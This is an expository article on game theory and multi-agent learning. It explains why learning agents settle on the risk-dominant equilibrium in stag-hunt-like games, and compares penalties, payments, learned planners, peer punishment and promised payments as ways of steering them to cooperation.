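# Steering learning agents toward better equilibria with penalties, payments or a temporary cooperative phase

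## Why learning agents settle for a worse equilibrium

Steering learning agents means changing the conditions under which they learn so that the group reaches a better stable outcome than it would unaided. The agents may be trading programs, robots, language models or people. Each agent makes a choice repeatedly, sees the reward and gradually shifts towards whatever has brought the highest reward. Because the others are also learning, the best choice for one agent depends on what the rest have learned so far. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect such groups to become common, because AI systems that adapt while in use have a competitive advantage over those that do not.

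A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and one can be worse for every agent than another. Agents that learn from their own rewards often reach an equilibrium, but it is frequently the worse one.

### One game and its threshold

The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can either hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or each catch hares alone. The payoffs below come from *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022), and *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) uses the same ones. Action A is hunting the stag, which is the cooperative action, and action B is hunting hares, which is the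 safe one. Each cell gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| Play B | c = 3 | d = 2 |

Mutual A and mutual B are both equilibria, because an agent that switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 2 to 0 in the second. Mutual A is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium. Mutual B is risk-dominant, meaning that B is the better action against a partner equally likely to choose either, earning 2.5 on average compared with 2 for A.

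Now take a large population whose members meet at random, and let x be the share that plays A. An A-player earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and a B-player earns cx + d(1 − x). The two are equal when (a − c)x = (d − b)(1 − x), which gives the cooperation threshold:

threshold = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

An agent loses d − b, here 2, by playing A against a B-player, and a − c, here 1, by playing B against an A-player. The threshold is 2/3, so cooperating gives the higher expected payoff only when more than two thirds of the others cooperate.

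If half the population plays A at the start, learning moves it towards B. The payoff advantage of A over B is 3x − 2, where x is the share of A-players, so it starts at −0.5 and reaches −0.8 by the time x has fallen to 0.4. The incentive to switch to B therefore grows as more agents switch. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium, and in this game the basin of mutual B runs from x = 0 up to 2/3. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) defines risk dominance by the larger basin, which is equivalent to comparing a + b with c + d. Here those sums are 4 and 5, so mutual B is risk dominant.

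Welfare also falls at first as cooperation spreads. Mohammadi and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff across the population, which for this game is 4x² + 3x(1 − x) + 2(1 − x)², where x is the share of cooperators. It equals 2 when nobody cooperates and 4 when everybody does, but it is below 2 for every share between zero and one third, because the few cooperators mostly meet B-players and earn nothing when they do. An intervention that brings 30% of the population to A and stalls there leaves the average at 1.97, slightly worse than no intervention.

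### Three ways of learning, one trap

The replicator dynamics describe a population in which an action spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, traces the equation to Taylor and Jonker in 1978. In the running game it reads:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2)

The first two factors are never negative, so the direction of change depends on the last one, which changes sign at 2/3. The equation comes from evolutionary biology, but *Preference graphs* (2025) points out that it is also the small-step limit of multiplicative weights. In this basic online learning method, an agent keeps a weight on each action and scales it up according to the payoff.

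A policy-gradient learner has adjustable numbers that set the probability of each action. After observing a reward, it adjusts them so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) derive how a common two-action version changes on average. If x is the learner's probability of cooperating and α its learning rate, then x changes at the rate 2αx²(1 − x)² times the payoff difference between the actions. The direction is the same as in the replicator dynamics, and only the speed differs. The squares matter for late intervention because they make learning slower once one action has become rare. For the same payoff difference, a policy-gradient learner that cooperates 5% of the time changes about 28 times more slowly than one that cooperates half the time, compared with about five times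 more slowly under the replicator equation.

Christianos and colleagues explain why policy-gradient agents settle for the worse equilibrium in this game. Training starts with nearly uniform policies, and designers often add a term that rewards randomness, which keeps the policies uniform for a while. Each agent's partner therefore plays A about half the time, so B pays 2.5 on average and A pays 2. Each agent shifts towards B, which makes A less attractive to its partner.

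Agents that learn by belief averaging, which game theorists call fictitious play, seem to work differently. Such an agent counts its partner's past actions, treats the frequency of A as the probability that the partner will play A next, and chooses the best reply. From here on, "trust" means such a learned probability that others will cooperate, whether the agent stores it explicitly or its policy merely implies it. In the running game, the agent plays A only if its trust exceeds 2/3. Suppose two agents start with trust of 1/2, as if each had already seen one A and one B. Both play B, so their trust falls to 1/3 after one round and 1/12 after ten. A partner would then have to play A 22 times in a row before A became the best reply.

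Agents following these rules never compare the two equilibria. They weight the payoff of 4 only by how often the partner plays A now or has played it in the past, and their shared preference for mutual A has no effect on either agent's update. Once mutual B is established, it resists small disturbances because it is evolutionarily stable in the sense described in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). A few newcomers playing A earn close to 0 in a population of B-players who earn close to 2, so A does not spread.

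When two individual learners replace the population, they have separate starting probabilities, x and y, and the basins become regions of a square. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) proves that in such two-action games the border consists of the paths that run into the mixed equilibrium, where each agent's two actions have the same expected payoff. In the running game, the mixed equilibrium is (2/3, 2/3) and the border is the curve x + y = x² + xy + y². Only about 26% of the square lies on the cooperative side. An agent that starts at one half needs a partner that starts above 0.81 for the pair to reach the cooperative equilibrium.

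In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) started pairs of policy-gradient learners from a grid of 441 points in a stag hunt and found that 27.0% of those points led to cooperation.

Learning agents don't always settle for the worse equilibrium, and the payoffs strongly affect whether they do. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) tested several algorithms on a stag hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 3 and 2, which has a threshold of 1/2. Three of the algorithms reached mutual stag hunting in all 30 runs, while the others were inconsistent. Christianos and colleagues ran two standard algorithms on all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two games in which both players have the same favourite outcome. Both algorithms failed to solve three of the games reliably. All three resembled the stag hunt, and the two symmetric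 ones have a threshold of exactly 1/2. At that threshold, agents that start by choosing each action with equal probability have no initial reason to prefer either one, so the algorithm and chance in the early samples can determine the outcome. At a threshold of 2/3, the same starting point favours the worse equilibrium.

The learning rule can matter more in games with more than two actions, where a single threshold no longer separates the basins of attraction. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (2016) compares these two rules in three-strategy games and finds that their basins coincide in some games and differ in others.

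### Fear and greed

The stag hunt is one of several games in which agents end up worse off than they could be, and the reason for defecting (choosing the non-cooperative action) is different in each. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) separates two reasons, fear and greed, and defines both as payoff differences. Fear is how much an agent loses by cooperating instead of defecting when the other agent defects (d − b in the notation above). Greed is how much it gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the other agent cooperates (c − a). The running game has a fear of 2 and a greed of −1, and its threshold is fear / (fear − greed).

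The last three rows below use the payoffs from Baumann and colleagues' experiments, with A as cooperation and B as defection.

| Game | a, b, c, d | Fear | Greed | Equilibria in which each agent plays one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 2 | −1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | −1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
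| Chicken | 3, 2, 3.5, 1 | −1 | 0.5 | one cooperates, the other defects |

In the prisoner's dilemma, fear and greed both favour defecting. With these payoffs, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the rest of the population does, so there is no threshold, and the population moves to mutual defection from any starting point where anyone defects. In chicken, where two drivers head for a collision, the worst outcome is that neither gives way. Cooperating earns more than defecting when fewer than two thirds of the others cooperate, and less when more than two thirds do. The same formula therefore gives a share of cooperators that the population moves towards, whereas in the stag hunt it gives one that the population moves away from.

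Whether an intervention can end depends on greed, the incentive to defect when others cooperate. The stag hunt is the only one of the three games in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium without intervention. A planner there has to get the agents across the threshold, after which the game's own payoffs sustain cooperation. In the other two games, agents still gain by defecting against cooperators, so support has to continue in some form. When Baumann and colleagues switched their planner off, reliable cooperation survived only in the stag hunt.

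Terminology in this area is not settled. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same objectives and "conflict" for failures among agents with different ones. Read strictly, these definitions put the stag hunt under conflict, since a player who hunts hare while their partner hunts stag gets 3 and the partner gets 0. Christianos and colleagues call it a no-conflict game because both players rank mutual A first. "No-conflict" fits the problem better because neither player has to give anything up at the better equilibrium.

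Steering agents from B to A, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, raises their payoff but makes it depend more on other agents. In the running game, A is the better choice only while the partner plays B less than a third of the time. In a multi-step stag hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the learners' risk-aversion setting determined where they ended up. The less risk-averse agents reached team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse settled near 20. But when the experimenters then perturbed the partner's behaviour, the risk-averse agents kept most of their return, while those that hunted stag lost much of theirs.

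### What a planner can change, and how to compare the results

A planner is an outside party that can alter the agents' rewards, training or partners but does not choose their actions in the original game. Changing rewards is the most direct option. The planner can subtract a penalty from the reward for the disfavoured action or add a non-negative payment to the reward for the favoured one. At a starting share of one half, any change worth more than 0.5 in A's favour reverses the direction of learning.

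A planner can also change what the agents expect of each other without changing the final game's payoffs. In a cooperative phase, agents cooperate for a limited period under altered conditions, so that their trust is above 2/3 when the original game returns. A designer with full control of training can build the expectation into the algorithm. Christianos and colleagues' method rates each action as if the partner will choose the reply that is best for the agent, so A is worth 4 and B is worth 3 whatever the partner actually does. It reached the better equilibrium in all 21 games on every run. However, the number of joint actions to evaluate grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the optimism is justified only when all agents have the same favourite outcome.

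The remaining option is to change how agents learn. Shcherbinin and colleagues added a correction for how an agent's current policy affects its partner's next updates, which raised the share of starting points leading to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. Mohammadi and colleagues make some agents more risk-seeking. An agent that gives enough extra weight to high payoffs will play A even when only 2% of the population does. In a population of 100 agents playing the running game, making 34 of them this risk-seeking is enough to make universal cooperation the long-run outcome when mistakes are rare. In a large population, making between about 4% and a third of agents risk-seeking produces a lasting split, in which those agents play A, the rest play B and the average payoff is below 2. Making the risk-seeking agents even more risk-seeking does not make up for having too few of them.

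Comparing such different interventions takes several measures. Success rate is the share of runs, or of starting points, that end at the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues use a stricter version, the probability that learners have entered, by a fixed deadline, a region from which ordinary learning provably converges to the target. Cost is the total the planner hands out or takes away, plus any reward the agents lose along the way. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, use a similar "steering cost", which covers the planner's payments, and a "steering gap", which measures how far the agents' final behaviour falls short of the best the planner could have hoped for.

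The third measure is how much the planner must know about the agents for the method to work. In a stag hunt that also has a threshold of 2/3, Huang and colleagues trained one payment strategy for agents with a high average learning rate and another for agents with a lower one. On the slower agents, the strategy for fast learners met the accuracy target in 13% of cases, compared with 99% for the strategy trained for slow learners. The strategy for slow learners worked on both groups, but it cost 8.2 on the fast learners when 5.6 would have been enough.

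The fourth measure is persistence, the amount of cooperation that remains after the planner withdraws. A small steering gap is not evidence of persistence, because Huang and colleagues measure the gap from the agents' behaviour at the last steered step. Agents that cooperate only because they are paid cannot be distinguished from agents that would cooperate anyway until the payments stop.

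## How penalties move a population of learners

Suppose that a planner in the running game subtracts a penalty f from the reward for the safe action B. The payoff advantage of A over B then rises from 3x − 2 to 3x − 2 + f, where x is the share of cooperators, and the cooperation threshold falls from 2/3 to:

threshold = (2 − f) / 3

When 10% of the population cooperates, the penalty must exceed 1.7 to bring the threshold below that share. A penalty of 1.6 leaves the threshold at 13%, so the population still drifts to B, only more slowly. The required penalty falls as cooperation spreads, and no penalty is needed once more than two thirds of the population cooperates. A planner that can observe the share of cooperators, x, could therefore start with a high penalty and lower it as x rises, keeping it just above 2 − 3x until no penalty is needed.

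A penalty makes A attractive only by making B worse. With 10% cooperators and a penalty of 2, the average reward for B drops from 2.1 to 0.1, while the average for A stays at 0.4. Nearly everyone is much worse off than before and stays that way until cooperators become common.

### What penalties cost compared with payments

A payment of the same size for A adds the same f to the payoff advantage, so it moves the threshold equally far. The population also moves at the same speed under the replicator dynamics, where only payoff differences matter. But the penalty falls on defectors and the payment goes to cooperators, so as cooperation spreads, total penalties fall towards zero and total payments rise. At a size of 2, with 10% cooperators, penalties take an average of 1.8 per agent each round and payments cost 0.2. With 99% cooperators, penalties take 0.02 and payments cost 1.98.

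The table adds up these amounts, per agent, while the replicator dynamics carry the population from 10% cooperators to the original threshold of 2/3.

| Size of penalty or payment | Total taken in penalties | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Penalties cost two to four times as much as payments over this stretch, but the agents pay them, and a planner that keeps the fines profits. A larger incentive costs less in total because the population crosses the threshold sooner. With an incentive of 1.8, most of the cost comes from the slow start, when the incentive barely outweighs the advantage of B.

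In a stag hunt, payments do better because the planner can stop at the threshold. The prisoner's dilemma has no such point, and the comparison depends on how close to full cooperation the planner wants to get. In *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*, Wang, Cao and Chen (2023) worked out the cheapest schedule for a version in which cooperating always costs an agent c. The incentive has to exceed c, and the cheapest one is a constant 2c. It is moderate because they square the total outlay at each moment before adding it up, which makes short bursts of spending expensive.

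In the formulas of Wang and colleagues, payments cost less than penalties if the starting share of cooperators is smaller than the share of defectors the planner will accept at the end, and more if it is larger. Raising cooperation from 10% to 80% costs 58% as much with payments as with penalties. Raising it from 10% to 99% costs 39% as much with penalties as with payments, because the last defectors convert slowly and a planner using payments has to reward almost everyone in the meantime. To go from 10% to 90%, it is cheapest to combine a half-size payment with a half-size penalty, which costs 21% less than either alone. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier policy, "first carrot, then stick", which switches from payments to penalties as cooperation grows and cost less in simulations than using either one throughout.

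### A planner that learns what to charge

These calculations assume that the planner knows the game and the agents' learning rule. In 2018, Baumann and colleagues built a planner that learns which incentives to give. Two policy-gradient agents play a game repeatedly, and each adjusts a single number that sets its probability of cooperating. The planner sees both actions and then raises or lowers each agent's reward by up to 3. It aims to maximize the sum of the agents' rewards before these changes.

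The planner's additions have no effect on that sum in the round in which it makes them. They change what the agents learn, and only through that how the agents play later. The planner therefore looks one update ahead:

1. It predicts each agent's next update. Agent i changes its number θᵢ by Δθᵢ, which is its learning rate ηᵢ times the slope of its total reward, including the planner's additions.
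2. It estimates how the updates will change welfare V, the sum of original rewards. For small updates, the change is about the sum over agents of Δθᵢ × ∂V/∂θᵢ.
3. It calculates how its own settings, θₚ, affect that estimate. If Vᵢᵖ is what agent i expects to receive from the planner, the slope is Σᵢ ηᵢ × (∂²Vᵢᵖ/∂θₚ∂θᵢ) × (∂V/∂θᵢ).
4. It subtracts a small charge for the size of its additions, whether positive or negative, and adjusts its settings in the direction that improves the result.

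In step 3, the second factor is how strongly a change in the planner's settings would push agent i towards cooperating, and the third is how much the group would gain from that shift. Suppose both agents in the running game cooperate half the time. If one shifts towards A, its own expected reward falls by 0.5 per unit of probability, but the pair's total rises by 2. The planner therefore learns to reward the shift.

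However, a planner that looks only one update ahead can steer the agents the wrong way. In the running example, the pair's total payoff changes at a rate of 6y − 1 as one agent shifts towards A, where y is the partner's probability of choosing A. This rate is negative when y is below 1/6, because an agent that hunts stag will usually be alone and catch nothing. The planner would then push the agents towards B, although mutual A is the best outcome. This problem could not appear in the experiments of Baumann and colleagues, because in all three of their games more cooperation by one agent never lowers the total.

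The agents in those experiments started with a 25% probability of cooperating and learned for 4,000 episodes with the planner. The researchers then switched the planner off and let the agents continue for another 4,000. The table gives averages over ten runs. Mutual cooperation would earn the pair 6 in every game.

| Game | Mutual cooperation: no planner | Planner on | After switch-off | Joint reward: no planner | Planner on | After switch-off |
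|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 2.02 | 5.98 | 2.60 |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 5.44 | 6.00 | 5.73 |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 2.00 | 5.96 | 5.99 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner began by paying for cooperation. Once the agents cooperated most of the time, penalising defection became cheaper, and the planner stopped paying for mutual cooperation. Its total spending levelled off as defection became rare. The charge in step 4 produced this sequence, which the researchers had not programmed.

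### What remains after the switch-off

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation rose slightly after the planner stopped, whereas it would have fallen if it had only been decaying slowly. The agents had started at 25% cooperation, below this game's threshold of 50%, and the planner had moved them above it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation almost disappeared. In chicken it averaged 53.8%, but the most that any equilibrium of that game allows is 44%, when both agents cooperate two thirds of the time. At least some runs therefore had not finished learning when the test ended, and a longer test would probably have found less cooperation. A planner could not have raised earnings much in chicken, since the agents already earned 5.44 of a possible 6 without one.

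A penalty that depends on circumstances can switch off repeatedly. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) models a prisoner's dilemma over a resource that cooperation restores and defection depletes. In one version, defectors pay a fine that shrinks to zero as the resource is depleted. If the fine exceeds the gain from exploiting a cooperator, full cooperation with an abundant resource is stable. Full defection with a depleted resource is also stable, because there is no longer a fine, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

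In the other version, the fine for defecting shrinks as the resource recovers. Full cooperation with an abundant resource is then unstable, however large the fine, because the fine disappears just as the resource recovers and defecting becomes advantageous again. The population can cycle between recovery and collapse. Cao and colleagues conclude that fines should come early. Their model also implies that, in a prisoner's dilemma, fines have to stay in force after conditions improve.

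### When the planner has less money or information

Baumann and colleagues also tested a revenue-neutral planner, which could move reward between the two agents but not add or remove any. Mutual cooperation hardly changed in chicken, at 98.9%, and fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt it averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points, which is consistent with seven successful runs and three complete failures.

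Redistribution could have worked in the stag hunt. With the paper's payoffs, moving more than 1 unit from a lone defector to a lone cooperator makes cooperating the better reply to either action. The planner was allowed to transfer that much, so in the failed runs it had not learned to do so. The paper instead suggests that the game calls for making mutual defection worse and mutual cooperation better, which redistribution cannot do for both agents at once.

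When the planner estimated rewards from sampled play instead of calculating them exactly, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in chicken. In the stag hunt it was still 96.0%, but the planner's average intervention grew from 0.45 to 4.89 per round. An imprecise planner can succeed in a stag hunt because it only needs to get the agents over the threshold, though its interventions may be more than ten times as large.

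### Learned incentives after 2018

In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) extended the planner to a game in which two agents move around collecting coloured coins, so the situation changes from one step to the next. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that the planner became numerically unstable when they tried it in a game of this kind.

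Their own planner also accounts for how the agents learn, but it measures the effect on new play. The agents update under the current incentives and play again. The planner then calculates how changing the incentives would have altered that update and, as a result, the new outcomes. In one test, Escape Room, some agents must pull a lever and lose 1 each so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. The planner can pay each agent up to 2. With five agents, two of whom must pull, the best possible total after subtracting the planner's payments is about 26, and the planner reached it.

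Yang and colleagues compared this with a planner that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats whatever has earned it more. The reinforcement-learning planner succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the random seed that had been used to tune its settings. This planner credits each incentive with the reward from the same episode, but agents respond to incentives only in later episodes, so it gets no information about whether an incentive worked.

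In a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses, Yang and colleagues' planner set income taxes to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It outperformed both the ordinary learning planner and a copy of the US federal tax schedule. In one run with agents already trained in an untaxed economy, however, it first taxed skilled agents heavily. By episode 1,300, incomes were almost equal, and measured welfare peaked because production had not yet reacted. Like the one-update planner in the running game, it had evaluated an incentive before its main effect appeared. Production then collapsed, reaching its lowest point around episode 8,900, before the planner changed the taxes and the economy recovered.

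*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) derives its taxes from the Pigovian tax in economics, which charges people for the harm they do to others. It measures an agent's effect on the group by how far total reward falls when that agent alone departs from the best joint action. In the running game, one agent switching from stag to hare reduces the pair's total from 8 to 3, but that agent loses only 1 while its partner loses 4. The planner takes a percentage of each agent's reward and returns it as allowances. It learns both rates by maximising total reward, with a further term that keeps taxes and allowances in balance.

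Researchers tested the tax and allowances in Cleanup, a game in which agents earn reward by picking apples, but apples grow only if someone clears waste, which earns nothing. With five agents, one became a full-time cleaner, two divided their time and two only picked apples. The pickers paid most of the tax, and the cleaner got its income from allowances. The game itself gives a full-time cleaner no reward, so this division of labour depends on the tax continuing.

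More recent planners need less knowledge than these methods, or use other tools. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes a planner that starts without knowing how the agents behave and has to infer private traits such as skill from their actions. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) lists planners that change who interacts with whom or design the rule for sharing a resource.

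### Punishment by the agents themselves

A central planner has to observe every agent, but agents can instead fine each other. Every agent benefits when defectors are fined, but only the punisher gives up payoff to impose the fine, so each agent does best by leaving the punishing to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested how punishment affects cooperation among learning agents. Five agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each round, partners could punish each other (direct punishment), randomly chosen outsiders could punish the players (third-party punishment), or both could. Each agent used separate neural networks for playing, punishing and, in some experiments, choosing a partner. Each punishment lowered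 the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3.

With a reward of 7 for punishing a defector, the punisher still had a net loss of 3 each time. Punishing a defector also raised the punisher's public reputation by 2 points, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. The agents did not learn to punish, and no population settled on cooperation, even though a good reputation should in theory attract better partners and make up for the loss. With a reward of 12, the punisher had a net gain of 2, and every population learned to cooperate.

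The simulation supplied the reward of 12, which amounts to an outside subsidy for enforcement, and a large one, since each fine takes only 3 from the defector. Under this remedy, the planner pays others to fine defectors instead of fining them directly.

Even with the subsidy, agents had to learn whom to punish. Under direct punishment, they often punished cooperators during the first 140 episodes or so, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors increased their reward, and cooperation spread quickly from about episode 350. As defectors became rare, agents gained less reward from punishing them and did so less often. Some agents went back to defecting, and cooperation levelled off below 100%. Populations without partner choice went through small cycles of defection and renewed punishment. Letting agents choose partners by reputation smoothed out these cycles.

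Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two produced the most. But some third parties kept punishing cooperators, which each time reduced their own reward by 10 and the target's by 3. As a result, direct punishment gave the highest total reward and the combination gave the lowest, the reverse of their ranking by cooperation.

Another remedy is to give the fine to the punisher. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien have each agent choose its own action and name an action to penalise. If its partner has taken the named action, the partner pays it a fixed amount. Punishing costs the punisher nothing, needs no outside money, and leaves the group's total reward unchanged. With a transfer of 2, pairs of simple learners in a prisoner's dilemma consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500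 steps, and the scheme also raised cooperation among 128 agents. However, the transfer is the same whichever action an agent names, so the scheme does not direct the fines at defectors. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate can earn money by penalising cooperation.

### Building the punishment rule into each agent

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the losses from punishment by limiting when agents punish. Each agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would reduce its own reward most. An agent treats an action as defection if the network gives that action a higher probability than random choice would, and the fine grows with that probability. The agent begins by punishing every defection. It then reviews successive periods of play and becomes less likely to punish again after each period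 in which punishing failed to reduce defection.

The analysis uses a public goods game. Five agents each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor δ, contributing is the better choice when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so δ must be above 0.1. In simulations, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every tested cost of punishing, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

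The calculation assumes that the other four agents punish. Each agent's punishment rule is fixed, and the agent learns only how to play the game. It cannot learn to leave the punishing to others, even if it would earn more that way, which is what Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents learned to do when punishing was a net loss. The method therefore suits a designer who controls all the agents. There is less reason to expect agents from competing developers to keep punishing.

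Tang and colleagues also tested four games played on a grid. In the stag hunt, catching a stag takes at least two of the four agents and earns a reward of 10 to share, while a single agent can catch a hare for a reward of 1. When each punishment took 0.4 from the punished agent and 0.4 from the punisher, the agents learned to hunt stags and earned a collective reward of 18.96. Agents trained with most of the other methods hunted hares instead, even though they could also punish.

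The researchers removed one part of the method at a time to find out which mattered. Keeping the probability of punishing at its maximum, instead of adjusting it, reduced the collective reward by less than 0.2% in every game, because agents that respond to fines soon give little reason to punish them. Adjusting the probability saved money only against opponents programmed to always defect. Replacing the trained defection detector with an untrained network reduced the stag-hunt reward from 18.96 to 0.014.

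### Fining the wrong agent

In the running game, detection errors weaken the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a share m of defectors escape the penalty and a share w of cooperators wrongly pay it. The average penalty is then f(1 − m) for playing B and fw for playing A, so the incentive to cooperate shrinks from f to f(1 − m − w). With 10% cooperators, the penalty needed rises from 1.7 to 2.1 if both error rates are 10%, and to 3.4 if both are 25%. If both are 50%, no penalty works, because cooperators and defectors pay equally often.

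A larger penalty can make up for moderate detection errors, but wrongful fines continue after everyone cooperates. With a penalty of 2.1 and an error rate of 10%, each cooperator loses an average of 0.21 per round. In a stag hunt, the planner can avoid this loss by ending the penalties once the population is past the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, the loss is permanent, and only better detection reduces it.

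Tang and colleagues' detector is one attempt at that. It doesn't need to be given a definition of defection, but it learns what hurts the observing agent, which may not be what hurts the group. Dasgupta and Musolesi discourage wrongful punishment by withholding any reward for it and lowering the punisher's reputation. But their agents see complete and accurate reputations, and the simulation's rules determine which punishments were just. Neither study measures how much cooperation remains as mistakes about who defected become more common.

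Agents can also see correctly who defected but misjudge how much the defectors earned. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, using a prisoner's dilemma where agents tend to copy others who seem to earn more. Without errors, whatever the share of cooperators, a combined payment and penalty must exceed 1, the cost of cooperating, for cooperation to spread. In one example, cooperators see defectors' payoffs as half their true size, and defectors see cooperators' payoffs as 10% too small. The incentive needed then depends on the share of cooperators. When cooperators are rare, it is 1.12, because a defector's payoff is mostly its fine and cooperators see only half of it. When nearly everyone cooperates, 0.65 is enough, because cooperators miss half of what defectors gain. With an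 incentive of 0.8, the population moves to full cooperation if more than 67.5% of agents cooperate at the start, and to full defection if fewer do.

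## Steering with payments and no fines

A planner that pays every cooperator spends the most when all the agents cooperate. It can avoid this by promising payments only for outcomes that stop occurring once agents respond to the offer. Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced this approach in 2004 as k-implementation, where k is the amount the planner ends up paying. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) builds on the case where k is zero.

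In the running game, suppose the planner promises 2 to any agent that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare. Against a stag hunter, hunting stag earns 4 and hunting hare earns 3. Against a hare hunter, both actions then earn 2. Hunting stag is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never the worse choice. With a promise of 2.1, it is strictly better in both cases. Two agents that believe the promise both hunt stag, and the planner pays nothing.

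The promised payment has to be at least as large as the game's fear, which is 2 here. Zhang and colleagues give a general version for games in which all agents choose once and at the same time. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the planner promises to pay 1 to each agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium while someone else does not. An agent can never gain more than 1 by deviating, so the promised payment is always at least as large as the gain. When everyone else plays their part, no payment is needed, because the target is an equilibrium and an agent gains nothing by deviating from it.

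Steering with payments alone is free only when the target outcome is an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. To offset that gain, the planner would have to pay each cooperator at least 1 in every round of mutual cooperation.

### Smaller subsidies for agents that reason about each other

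If agents reason about each other, a planner may not have to make the desired action dominant for all of them. In *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, Heijmans (2023) considers two players who can each join a project at a cost c and earn b if both join. If the players may hold any belief about each other, the planner has to cover one player's whole cost, which makes joining dominant for that player. The other then joins without a subsidy.

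Heijmans instead assumes that each player sees a slightly noisy signal of how attractive the alternative to joining is. This uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium, in which each player acts as if the other were equally likely to join or stay out. A subsidy of c − b/2 for each player is then enough. If c is 2 and b is 3, each player gets 0.5, for a total of 1 instead of 2. A subsidy to one player also makes joining safer for the other, but only if both players know about both subsidies.

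In the running game, the same reasoning gives a subsidy of just over 0.5 for hunting stag. This works for learners only if about half of them already cooperate. If 10% cooperate, the subsidy has to exceed 1.7, as a penalty would.

Heijmans also argues for moderate subsidies when the planner does not know which outcome is best. One of the paper's examples is the light-water nuclear reactor, which came to dominate after Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy favoured it. Two competing designs now appear to have been better.

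### What learners cost to steer

A promise has no effect on learners that respond only to rewards they have received, until one of them hunts stag alone and collects. Such a planner therefore has to make some payments. In a population where a share x cooperates, a promise of k to lone stag hunters changes the payoff advantage of A over B from 3x − 2 to:

3x − 2 + k(1 − x)

With k = 2 this equals x, so cooperation spreads from any positive share, but slowly at first. With k = 4 it equals 2 − x, which is largest when cooperators are rarest. Under the replicator dynamics, moving the population from 10% cooperators to full cooperation costs a total of 4.6 per agent with k = 2 and 2.6 with k = 4. The planner can leave the promise in place permanently, because once everyone cooperates there are no lone stag hunters to pay. An ordinary payment of 4 for every stag hunted would keep costing 4 per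 agent per round.

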